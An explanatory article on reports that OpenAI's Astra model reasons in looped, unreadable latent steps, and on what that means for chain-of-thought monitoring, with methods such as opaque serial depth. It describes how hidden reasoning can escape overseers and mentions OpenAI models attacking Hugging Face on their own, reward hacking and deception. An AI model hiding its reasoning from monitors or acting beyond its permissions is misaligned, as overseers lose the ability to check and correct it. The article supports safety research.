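On September 1, 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make OpenAI's forthcoming model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form people can't read.) The report likened the design to that of Geiping and colleagues, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post points out that such a model passes no more hidden information between positions than an ordinary transformer does. If the report is right, Astra resembles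 Huginn much more than Coconut.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture.

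OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not give the model's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert this limit into a figure, but they can still use it as a ratio. With six latent steps, Coconut can make seven passes through GPT-2's twelve layers before writing anything, for a total of 84 layers in sequence, seven times as many as usual. A model with at most twice GPT-4's depth would have to write down its intermediate results far more often.

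Critics were still worried. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Several experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, was calmer, arguing that more loops may let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but that a larger model would have the same effect. That comparison is fair for a few loops, but extra loops need no extra parameters, so a developer could add loops more easily than enlarge the model.

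OpenAI's later statements are about monitoring in general. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on September 6, that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is progressively diminishing. He also said that month that monitoring might get harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported OpenAI research on the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. They do count architecture as a cause, which is compatible with Pachocki's statement if it is a minor one.

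In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on December 5, 2026, draganover still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer. The press reports and Pachocki's limit on depth do not establish how many loops Astra runs, which layers it repeats or what its state contains after each loop, and neither do results from GPT-2 or Huginn. Researchers can directly examine a newer looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, because Thinking Machines Lab released it with its weights in November. It runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company says looping helps the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens.

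### What this means for oversight

Developers already use written reasoning to oversee AI agents. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several AI companies and institutes, including Pachocki, called this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They asked developers to assess and report how well people can monitor the reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network gave Kahn an example of why such monitoring matters. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack.

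Reading latent steps could not simply replace this. If a model bypasses those steps, as Coconut does on ProsQA, an overseer who reads them might learn what the model will say but not whether it followed the links or relied on a cue.

Even if the latent steps carry the computation, a readable pattern can mislead an overseer, because the answer may not depend on the number the overseer reads. An overseer could also miss readable information by using the wrong readout method. In Lu and colleagues' results, such an overseer would have found meaningless words in vectors that another method could read as digits. Logging a looped model's state after each loop might help less than hoped if it yields only earlier drafts of the same word.

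The results on small models give some grounds for optimism. When Coconut and CODI depend on their latent steps for arithmetic, those steps often contain a recognisable solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that a decoded solution can be useful even without proof that the model used it. Written reasoning isn't always faithful either, but it has helped researchers catch reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

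Forward chaining would be hard to extend to deception, the behaviour that overseers worry about most. Arithmetic has only a few operations, and a researcher can predict the effect of changing a number. A plan to deceive someone has no comparable list of possible steps, and no simple edit would show which step a vector encodes.

Overseers can also limit hidden reasoning without reading it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a system can run without producing anything readable. A developer can work this out before training from the architecture, training recipe and intended use. The result is an upper limit on hidden computation, not a measure of how well a model uses it. Redwood therefore recommends tracking it alongside monitorability and tests of what models can do without written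 reasoning.
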